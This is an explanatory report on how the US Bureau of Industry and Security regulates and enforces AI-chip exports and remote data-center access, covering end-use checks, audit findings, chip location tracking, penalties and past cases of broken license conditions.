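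Resellers create another problem because the rule covers indirect access. If the operator of the Johor data center rents 800 H200s to a Singapore cloud company, it needs to ask who that company's customers are. The cloud company may refuse to name them, since the operator could try to win their business. The operator could ask for a written promise instead, but that has the same weaknesses as an end-user certificate.

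Some operators will also have to know what their customers are computing. The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But a company like ByteDance recommends videos and also develops language models, and it can use the same chips for both. An operator that relies on the exemption should probably sign a contract that limits the customer to recommendation, and watch for signs of other work, such as hundreds of chips running together for weeks.

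### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centers that supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. A separate clause lets qualifying shipments already on their way finish by December 21, 2026.

BIS can take that long or longer to decide an ordinary license application. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting in February, and one that first spent a month investigating its customers would be in a worse position.

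The penalty for missing the deadline is vague. BIS says such data centers must get a license or "face future export restrictions". This could mean that BIS will refuse them more chips, which would have little effect on an operator that already has all it needs. BIS may have threatened future restrictions instead of calling a continued rental a violation because continuing an old rental may not involve any new export or transfer.

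### The dispute over past deployments

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators have reason to worry, because the government normally has five years to seek a fine for an export violation.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a license to ship advanced chips for companies with Chinese headquarters. If a Malaysian company built a data center to one Chinese tenant's specifications and leased it all the capacity for five years, the government could already argue that the chips were really for the tenant and the Malaysian company was little more than a landlord.

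Operators can answer that BIS had twice told the industry that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. In May 2025 BIS warned that a license might be necessary if a cloud provider knew it would train models for Chinese companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but a warning about those uses suggests that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that BIS's 2026 guidance about Chinese-owned buyers outside China did not require data centers to stop using their chips. Parekh argues that the US government had chosen most of this system, and for good reasons.

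The operators have the better case on ordinary cloud rentals. If the older controls already covered these rentals, the government would probably not have needed a new rule or given existing services 90 days. The government's case is stronger where a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled them from the start, because the data center may then have been the end user in name only.

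### How BIS could catch a violation

BIS gets no automatic record of who logs in to a data center in Johor. Whoever ships the chips files the monthly reports for American companies, and if the shipper is a server maker, it may know little about its customer's customers. A visiting official can count servers but may not be able to tell who is using them, because a login that appears to come from Singapore might be from an employee there or from someone in Shenzhen using a relay.

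The best evidence is probably commercial. A tenant that rents 5,000 chips signs a contract and pays large bills, and the operator may have shown the contract to a bank to get a loan. The operator's employees also know who the big customers are, and tips have exposed several earlier diversions. A Chinese developer might also reveal where it trained a model in a technical paper. But BIS can't easily make a foreign operator hand over its records unless the operator has a license that requires it or has business in the United States that it doesn't want to lose.

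The US government responds partly by putting pressure on other governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. The threat of these penalties gives Malaysia a reason to look for violations itself, though honest Malaysian operators could also be punished for others' violations.

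The government accepts these difficulties because, it argues, access to so much computing power could help China develop models for its military and intelligence services, including for cyber-espionage and weapons design. A rule that stopped only the largest and most visible rentals would still make that development harder. In the statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an important step.

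Even perfect enforcement would leave a gap, because the threshold seems to apply to each data center or linked group. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators without any operator exceeding the threshold. Training one large model across ten separate sites would be slow and difficult, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can answer different users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use, although BIS says it is concerned about both. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis similarly expects that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them overseas.

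Commerce issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public has until January 19, 2027 to comment, and BIS could still revise the threshold or explain what makes data centers linked after that. Operators that ask BIS for help before then may struggle to get a clear answer, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

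Many companies have delayed or cancelled AI cloud business rather than wait for clarification. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in such delays and cancellations since the rule came out.

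## Checking the end user on site

Some months after the 100 servers reach Johor, an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may ask to see them. This type of end-use check is called a post-shipment verification. A pre-license check takes place before export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The year before, it completed just over 1,440 in 60 countries, according to *Export Enforcement*, its review of 2024. Only 54 of the 1,840 were pre-license checks, so BIS usually visits buyers after they have the goods, when it is too late to refuse the license. BIS processes about 30,500 license applications a year, so roughly one in 565 leads to a visit before the goods ship.

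### Choosing which buyers to visit

A check begins when an export compliance specialist, an analyst at BIS, searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky deals. The specialist can choose exports that needed no license as well as licensed ones. An official could therefore visit the Norwegian data center whose chips needed no license, but would have no license conditions to check.

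The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how specialists made these choices for Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was refusing most licenses for those two countries, so the specialists mainly looked for goods that might reach them through other countries. This kind of rerouting is also the main worry about AI chips in Southeast Asia.

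The auditors interviewed all eight specialists responsible for these checks. BIS issues targeting guidelines every year, but most of the specialists did not mention using them, and one didn't know about them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None had carried out a risk assessment of their region, and they kept no records of why they had chosen one shipment over another.

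BIS tracks checks in a system it designed to manage investigations. The system can't combine data from different sources or suggest shipments to check, so specialists searched millions of records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. They kept their results in spreadsheets. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain databases and had to work from spreadsheets from colleagues.

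The inspector general had reported similar problems in 2020. BIS responded by writing guides that explained how to enter data into the system but not how to choose which shipments to check.

The auditors also asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush their visits. Officers with a quota could indeed fill it with quick visits to cooperative companies, but the auditors had not asked for a quota, and they pointed out that BIS already sets a target for checks in its annual performance plan.

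### How much BIS checks in China

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. The last column of this table divides exports by verifications:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Exports per verification |
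|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,638 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,607 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,636 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,013 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,266 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,563 |

BIS therefore selected about one export in 14,600 for a verification. The 9.35 million are all exports, not only those that needed a license, so they include farm products and other goods that no one would send an official to inspect, as well as goods that other agencies control. BIS reasonably objected on the same grounds to a similar comparison in the inspector general's Russia audit. The auditors don't say how many of the exports to China had licenses, so readers can't use their figures to calculate what share of licensed goods BIS checked.

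Counting shipments is also a poor way to measure coverage of AI chips, because a shipment of one spare part counts the same as a shipment of 1,000 servers. The House committee's records show that nine buyers account for about two-thirds of the AI chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 (about 572,000 of 879,868). A small team could visit all nine companies in a year, but it would have much more trouble visiting every data center where those companies might put the chips.

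### Finding an officer to go

Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. Special agents based in the United States make what BIS calls Sentinel trips to countries that no officer covers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 12 officers abroad in mid-2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. They were posted in Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. If these 12 officers did 88 percent of the year's checks, they did an average of about 135 each, or more than one every two working days. They also had to arrange the visits, travel, write reports and work with local authorities.

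No officer was posted in Malaysia, so a request to visit a site in Johor would probably go to Singapore, just across the strait. An officer could make that trip in a morning. Visiting a data center in northern Thailand or eastern Indonesia would take much longer.

The number of officers has since grown. The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that the 2027 budget request would raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* confirms that the 40 new posts would be for export control officers. At the 2025 rate, 65 officers could do nearly 9,000 checks a year, but new officers need time to learn the job, and the specialists would have to find that many shipments worth checking.

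More officers won't help if BIS loses track of the checks they need to do. Of the 642 verifications in China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in the tracking system months or years later, and BIS had never conducted 23 of them. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The system doesn't alert anyone to overdue checks, so a supervisor has to open each record to find them.

The 23 missed verifications covered about $1.75 million of goods, an average of $76,000 per verification. BIS had the auditors black out the types of goods in the public version. These sums are small compared with an order for AI servers, but a small shipment can matter if it contains a critical part. BIS has since flagged the buyers for extra scrutiny if they try to buy more American goods.

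### Getting permission to enter

BIS agents can get a warrant to search premises in the United States, but they have no power to enter premises abroad. If a site manager in Johor, Malaysia, refuses to let an officer in, the officer has to leave.

Officials' access to a site depends first on the buyer's consent. BIS can require the data center to admit officials as a license condition, and a company that wants Validated End User status has to agree to on-site reviews. An exporter can also ask the buyer to promise access in the end-user certificate. But a company that later buys the servers secondhand may not have made any such promise. The data center may also rent space in a building where the landlord controls entry.

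The host government also has to agree to the visit, or at least not object. BIS specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both beforehand, and the officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and local officials. Some governments send their own officials along, which can help because they may have the power to demand records, but it also means more people know about the visit in advance.

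The third reason a company lets an officer in is that it fears losing access to American technology. A company that turns officials away may find it harder to get its next license, and since November 2026 BIS has threatened penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. This pressure works best on a company that plans to buy more chips.

End-use visits in China follow a special arrangement that the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce made through an exchange of letters in 2004. American officials send their requests to the ministry, which arranges the visits and takes part in them. The ministry also issues China's End-User Statements, so it already knows about many of the purchases.

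The arrangement gives BIS a regular way to ask but doesn't force the ministry to answer. By 2022 checks in China had largely stalled, partly because of the pandemic. On October 7 of that year, the same day it announced the first AI chip controls, BIS adopted a policy for cases in which a foreign government prevents a check:

1. If BIS asks for a check and the government's inaction prevents it for 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Exporters can't use license exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before they ship goods that require no license.
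2. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much stricter Entity List.

The policy can punish a company that would willingly have allowed a check. BIS accepted this because a company facing a listing has a strong reason to lobby its own ministry, which may listen to a big local employer even when it would ignore an American embassy.

The early results differed by country. In December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because it could not complete theirs. The table above shows that verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the policy did. The threat of listing probably contributed to the increase, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that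 winter, so the policy was not the only cause. The policy had little chance of working in Russia, where the government had few American exports left to lose.

### At the data center

Before the visit, the specialist tries to collect the license with all its conditions, the invoice, the shipping documents and a description of the goods, though this is not mandatory. Without the invoice, an officer in Johor may be able to count 100 servers but can't tell whether they are the same 100 that came from Texas.

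With the right documents, the officer can check the serial numbers on the servers against those on record. Labels are weak evidence, because someone can move a label to another machine. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the accused set up dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had left for China. A better test is to have the operator switch on a server and display the serial numbers stored in its chips. An empty case would fail this test, although a determined cheat could try to fake the display.

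Advance notice is a harder problem. If the officer has to agree a date with the company and its government, a dishonest operator has time to borrow servers from another site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post on a bill in Congress, argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, as they do for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors work under agreements in which governments accept inspections, sometimes at short notice, while BIS has to negotiate many of its visits one by one.

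The officer also has to find out who is using the chips, which counting them doesn't reveal. The officer would need to see customer contracts, bills and access records, and know enough about cloud computing to notice if something was missing from them. The operator can refuse to show these records if the license doesn't require it to keep and share them.

### Rating the visit

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings:

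- **Favorable** means that the buyer is using the goods in full compliance with the license and the export rules.
- **Unfavorable** means that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user or place.
- **Unverified** means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or wasn't at its address.

The data center in Johor would get an unfavorable rating if it had sold 40 servers across town without permission. It would get an unverified rating if the officer found a locked building and nobody answered the phone. If all 100 servers were there but the officer couldn't see who was using them, the right rating would be less clear, because the officer wouldn't know enough to justify a favorable one.

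At BIS, the specialist enters the result in the tracking system and a supervisor makes the final decision. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that 111 of them, or 71 percent, lacked shipping records or other evidence in the system. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of these. For seven, they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes had to choose a rating without seeing the officer's photographs, emails or shipping documents.

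This makes the ratings hard to defend, even if they were right. If a company disputes an unfavorable rating three years later and the officer has moved to another job, BIS may need those photographs.

Officers carried out 174 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal year 2022 and 502 in fiscal year 2023. BIS rated 544 of the 676 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. All but two of the unfavorable ratings came in fiscal year 2023.

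BIS told the auditors that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent had unfavorable results. The checks did find suspicious companies, but most of those results were "unverified", and only 38 checks, or 5.6 percent of the total, found signs of a violation. BIS also has no random sample for comparison, so it can't show that its specialists choose which companies to check better than chance would.

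### Closing the file and following up

Once an officer's results arrive, BIS guidance gives specialists ten days to send a favorable result to a supervisor and five days to send an unfavorable or unverified one. If the result is bad, the specialist should put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers extra screening of future license applications. An unfavorable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation.

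The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that 76 verifications in China and Hong Kong stayed open past the deadline. Half had been open for more than a year and two for more than four years. In most cases an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had never rated the result and sent it on. As a result, specialists failed to start preliminary investigations for five verifications and left Chinese companies off the watch list after 13 bad results.

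The visits to those companies had no effect on their next orders. Officials had found problems on site, but the watch list would not have warned the staff reviewing new applications. BIS took the missing steps after the auditors pointed them out.

The Russia audit had similar findings:

- Specialists opened no investigation for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks.
- They put companies on the watch list on time after only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. After 15 they never did, and the longest delay was 706 days.
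- They put companies on the public Unverified List after only 8 of the 94, and told the auditors that they should have nominated companies after 19 more.

In one of these cases, a company had ignored the request for a check and had no office in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but no one did. Supervisors blamed staff turnover and the heavy workload created by the sanctions on Russia. The second explanation is plausible, since the number of Russia-related checks nearly tripled in a year.

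An exporter in Texas can't see BIS's internal watch list, but it can see the Unverified List, and it might have refused to sell to the company in Hong Kong if BIS had named it there. Leaving such companies off the list also weakens BIS's best argument for access, because companies have less reason to help arrange a check if they can see that others refused one and nothing happened.

BIS agreed to both recommendations in the China audit, which would require supervisors to track each verification from approval to closure and report on it to the head of enforcement. It objected to the broader finding that it had not done enough to enforce export controls on China, arguing that end-use checks are only part of that work. The auditors agreed, but called the checks the main way BIS verifies that goods have not been diverted.

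Both audits end before BIS approved H200 sales to China, and neither reports separate results for AI chips, so they are evidence of how BIS handles checks in general. A billion-dollar order would probably get more attention than the average shipment, but BIS would still have to use the same tracking system unless it has replaced that system by then.

### How arms checks compare

The State Department runs a similar program, called Blue Lantern, for weapons that American companies sell abroad. It carries out several hundred checks a year, mostly through embassy staff, and reports the results to Congress. In most years, it has rated between a fifth and a third of the checks unfavorable.

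That is at or above the rate in BIS's Russia checks, but the two agencies count differently. The State Department can give an unfavorable rating when a company refuses to cooperate or when officials can't confirm that it received the goods. BIS would call many of those cases unverified, so the fairest comparison is with its combined figure of almost 20 percent.

Neither figure shows how often buyers cheat, because both agencies look for suspicious deals to check. Blue Lantern also covers different goods. Arms and military parts are often easier to hide than AI servers, but they can't be rented out over the internet.

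### How many chips to count

With only 100 servers to check in Johor, the officer should look at all of them. A large data center may have 10,000 chips, and checking every serial number could take days, so the officer can check a random sample instead.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 chips are gone. A chip picked at random has a 95 percent chance of being there. The chance that 60 such chips are all there is about:

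0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The officer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are gone, a sample of 60 would miss the theft more often than not. The officer would need about 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The sample depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing, not on the size of the site. If 5 percent of the chips were missing from a data center with 100,000, about 60 would again be enough. A few officers can therefore check very large sites, provided that these assumptions hold:

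- The officer has a complete list of the chips that should be there and picks the sample from it. If the operator supplies the list, it can leave out the chips it sold.
- The officer chooses at random and can reach every chip. A host who says that one hall is closed for maintenance could be hiding all the gaps there.
- The officer can tell a real chip from a fake one or from a chip with a borrowed label.
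- Nobody brings in replacements before the visit or moves chips between halls during it.

The officer also has to spread the sample across the building. H200 servers hold eight chips each, and a thief would normally take whole servers. If the officer saves time by checking every chip in eight servers, those 64 chips give only eight separate chances to find a gap. With 5 percent of the servers missing, the chance of noticing falls to about one in three.

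A chip may be missing because it failed and the operator sent it back for repair, so its absence doesn't prove that anyone diverted it. If 1 percent of the chips are away for legitimate reasons, a random sample of 60 has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one. The officer then has to ask for the repair records and check them with the manufacturer.

The calculation also covers only sites that BIS decides to visit. If the specialists never choose the data center that is selling its servers, the officers' counts at other sites won't reveal those sales, however accurate they are.

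### Chips that report where they are

An AI chip could help with this by reporting its own location. One method is to have it exchange messages with a trusted server at a known place and measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometers of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster. The check works only if each chip holds a secret key that no one can copy to a computer in Johor.

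With regular reports from every chip, BIS would have to guess less about where to send its officers. It could start with sites where many chips had stopped reporting or had reported from the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that this would let BIS focus its limited resources on smuggling. Officers would still need to investigate, because a chip that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. The reports also wouldn't show who was using the chips, so they would miss a data center that kept its chips but rented them to a barred customer.

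The Chip Security Act would write requirements of this kind into law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the effort more urgent.

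Under the committee's version, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable with techniques feasible at enactment. The 800 chips already in Johor would apparently need one only if they moved again.

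The bill doesn't require location signals. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), included options such as periodic on-site audits, location checks through a trusted server, and certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips. Rehman reads the committee's version as letting Commerce choose any one of them. If Commerce chose on-site audits for every advanced chip abroad, BIS's officers could not carry them all out, and private auditors would have to do most of them.

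In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

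On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The software can track processors for US government audits. This would be a private requirement and would not cover every buyer.

The act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. If the President signs the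 bill in December with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

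## Acting on a breach

Suppose the officer who visits Johor finds 60 servers instead of 100, and the manager admits selling the other 40 to a dealer who shipped them to Shenzhen. BIS now has to decide what to do about a Malaysian company that it can't search or arrest. These are its main options:

| Response | Legal basis and what the government must show | Who decides, and how fast | How to challenge it | Effect on a foreign company with no US assets |
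|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | EAR Part 766; a violation may have occurred | BIS's enforcement office; no deadline | No penalty to appeal | Almost none |
| Civil penalty | Section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act; a violation is more likely than not, usually whatever the company intended | BIS in a settlement, otherwise a judge and the head of BIS; often years | Hearing before an administrative law judge, then the head of BIS, then the courts | BIS may never collect, but can make future exports depend on payment |
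| Criminal prosecution | Section 1760; a willful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Justice Department charges, a court decides; months or years | Ordinary criminal appeal | Little, unless another country arrests or extradites someone |
| License revocation | EAR Part 750; no fixed standard | BIS; at once | Written appeal to the head of BIS | Stops only goods it hasn't received |
| Denial order | EAR Parts 764 and 766; a violation, certain convictions or, for a temporary order, an imminent violation | BIS; days for a temporary order, longer for others | Administrative law judge or head of BIS | Severe, because nobody may supply it with items subject to the EAR |
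| Unverified List | EAR section 744.15; BIS can't confirm the company's good faith | BIS; can start after 60 days if a government blocks a check | Ask for removal and let BIS complete the check | Moderate |
| Entity List | EAR section 744.11; reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to see a threat to US security or foreign policy | Majority of the four-department End-User Review Committee; weeks or months | Written request to the committee, which must agree unanimously to remove a company | Severe |
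| "Is informed" letter | Several sections of EAR Part 744; an unacceptable risk of a restricted use or diversion | BIS; as soon as the exporter receives it | No hearing, but the exporter can apply for a license | Cuts it off only from suppliers that got the letter |

BIS can combine these measures. For example, it might fine the Texan exporter for failing to pass on the conditions, put the data center on the Entity List and refer the dealer to prosecutors.

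### Warnings and charges

Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, the bureau's enforcement office can send a warning letter if it thinks a violation may have occurred but doesn't justify a fine. It can also send one for a minor or technical breach by a company that tried to comply. A data center that filed a report a week late might get such a letter.

BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. It also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. Stopping a shipment is much more useful than fining someone for it later, but BIS can stop one only if it becomes suspicious in time.

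To start a civil case, BIS sends a charging letter, which sets out the facts, the rules it believes the company broke and the possible sanctions. If the company doesn't answer within 30 days, it loses by default. Most companies that do answer settle, often before BIS formally files the charges.

Settlements can take years. Applied Materials made its unlicensed reexports between March 2021 and June 2022 and settled in February 2026. An AI chip might do most of its useful work before a case like this settles.

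Companies that report themselves usually pay smaller penalties. BIS revised its guidance on self-disclosure and penalties in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes how self-reporting helped Exyte, a German engineering company whose Chinese affiliate had supplied a listed chipmaker. Exyte paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million.

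### Cutting off supplies

A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports of anything subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying the company with such items. It normally also bars others from servicing US-exported items the company already has. It is therefore one of the few sanctions that could affect chips already running in Johor, because the manufacturer might no longer be allowed to repair them.

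The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. Longer orders usually follow a violation or a conviction. In 2024, BIS denied the export privileges of USGoBuy, a parcel-forwarding company, for three years because it kept breaking the rules and hadn't fixed earlier compliance problems.

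BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a conviction or a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a listed company has little chance of overturning its listing in court. This makes the list easy to use against foreign companies, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct.

Nominations by enforcement officials led to more than 340 additions to the Entity List in 2024. BIS added no one in the first half of 2026, according to Miller Chevalier. At least one foreign company very likely deserved listing in those six months, so the threat of being listed probably depends as much on trade policy as on what companies do.

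An "is informed" letter tells a particular exporter that it needs a license for a particular item or customer. BIS sent one to Applied Materials in September 2020 about the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, as Mondaq reports, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. For those three months, BIS could control Applied Materials' sales without imposing the same requirement on every other supplier. But the customer can look for a supplier that hasn't received a letter.

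All these measures depend on exporters noticing them. In June 2024 BIS began listing addresses that shell companies used, including one in Hong Kong. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, asked the vendor of its screening software whether the program would catch such addresses, and the vendor said it was working on it. A Teledyne FLIR affiliate then made eight shipments to the Hong Kong address before an employee noticed a warning in February 2025.

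### Fines and funding

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026), he compared the $374,000 with the arms export law's limit of $1.2 million per violation.

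The fixed amount matters for cheap goods. Vizocom, which sold antennas to the US Navy for $165,109.50, got a penalty of $374,474, more than twice the price of the antennas. BIS let it pay in 20 installments over five years. But for any transaction above about $187,000, twice the value is more than the fixed amount, and a single server with eight H200s can cost more than $187,000. Raising the fixed amount to $1.2 million would therefore make no difference to a sale of 40 servers.

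Peters also said that enforcement had $87 million in funding in fiscal year 2025 and produced $192 million in criminal and civil penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Together these sums exceed the funding, but they are a poor measure of how well BIS prevents diversion, which is its purpose, because a year with no violations would produce no fines.

Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of the roughly $108 million in civil penalties. The other 52 actions averaged about $250,000. BIS also counted 65 criminal convictions, but some were for smuggling guns to Mexico or filing false papers for stolen vehicles, so the total is a poor measure of how many chip smugglers BIS catches.

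Some companies don't pay the full amount. KPMG (2026) describes a case in which BIS suspended a $1.7 million penalty on a Californian manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two listed Chinese companies. The manufacturer had no formal compliance program and stopped the sales when BIS told it about the rule. Suspending the penalty seems reasonable for a company that didn't know it needed a license, but it is unlikely to deter companies that know they need one.

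Foreign companies do pay penalties if they need access to the American market or American goods. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36.2 million, and BIS suspended about $3.6 million of it to credit Bosch for profits it was giving up in a parallel settlement. Exyte had to pay its penalty to keep its export privileges, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. A shell company that plans to close after one deal has no reason to pay a penalty or protect its export privileges.

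### Three cases of broken conditions

In September 1994 the Commerce Department let the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sell used machine tools to CATIC, a Chinese state company. The tools had made parts for American bombers and missiles. CATIC was supposed to use them to make parts for 40 passenger jets at a machining center it hadn't built yet. The license conditions required CATIC to use the tools only for this program and to store them in one place until the center was ready.

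CATIC sent six of the machines to a factory in Nanchang that made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles. McDonnell Douglas reported this to the government in April 1995. GAO found that Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licenses for four machines that hadn't shipped, and six months to open a formal investigation. Commerce also rejected a request from its Los Angeles office for a temporary denial order against CATIC, according to the House Select Committee that later investigated Chinese acquisition of American technology.

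Commerce refused to let the tools stay in Nanchang, and they were moved to an approved factory in Shanghai before anyone in Nanchang misused them. The condition about where to store the tools helped because being in the wrong city was enough to show a breach, and nobody had to prove what the Nanchang factory was making with them. A condition tying AI servers to one building would be similarly easy to check.

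McDonnell Douglas paid a $2.12 million civil penalty in November 2001, the maximum for the alleged violations, according to BIS's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001). The allegations included false statements in the license applications and broken license conditions. Boeing (2001), which by then owned the company, announced that the Justice Department had dropped all criminal charges against McDonnell Douglas. A group of Chinese state companies and their American affiliates paid $1.32 million and lost their export privileges. One affiliate, TAL Industries, also pleaded no contest to a criminal charge, and the court convicted it and fined it $1 million.

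In 1998 and 1999, Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, received seven licenses to export high-performance computers or upgrades to countries including China and Russia. Each license required Sun to send the Commerce Department copies of the shipping documents after the first shipment. Sun shipped the goods but didn't send the copies, and BIS charged it with seven violations.

BIS also charged Sun over upgrades for customers in Colombia and Venezuela. Sun had delivered the upgrades to intermediaries and couldn't verify that they reached the customers named in the licenses. The Texan server maker would have the same problem if it handed its servers to the reseller in Singapore and never found out whether they got to Johor.

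In 2003, Sun agreed to pay $269,000 to settle 24 charges, eight of them for broken license conditions. Others concerned unlicensed sales to military users in China and Egypt, which were much more serious than missing copies. According to BIS's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003), BIS also denied Sun's export privileges for a year but suspended the denial, so Sun could continue exporting.

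In May 2020 BIS licensed Teledyne FLIR to send a $1,000 thermal camera from Europe to its Shanghai affiliate for demonstrations. The affiliate had to record the date and general location of each demonstration, who saw it, the license number and the camera's model or serial number. For about three years, it failed to keep those records.

Teledyne FLIR admitted this and 18 other violations and agreed to pay $1 million, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*. The other charges involved shipments without licenses and a pricing arrangement partly designed to avoid needing a license. Nobody can tell how much of the $1 million was for the missing records, but the case shows that BIS will enforce a record-keeping condition even when the equipment is cheap and BIS doesn't allege misuse. This is encouraging for conditions that require a data center to keep a list of its remote users,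 because BIS could punish the operator for not having the list without proving who had logged in.

All three cases ended in settlements with companies that had business in the United States. BIS is not known to have punished a foreign data center for breaking a condition on an AI chip license.

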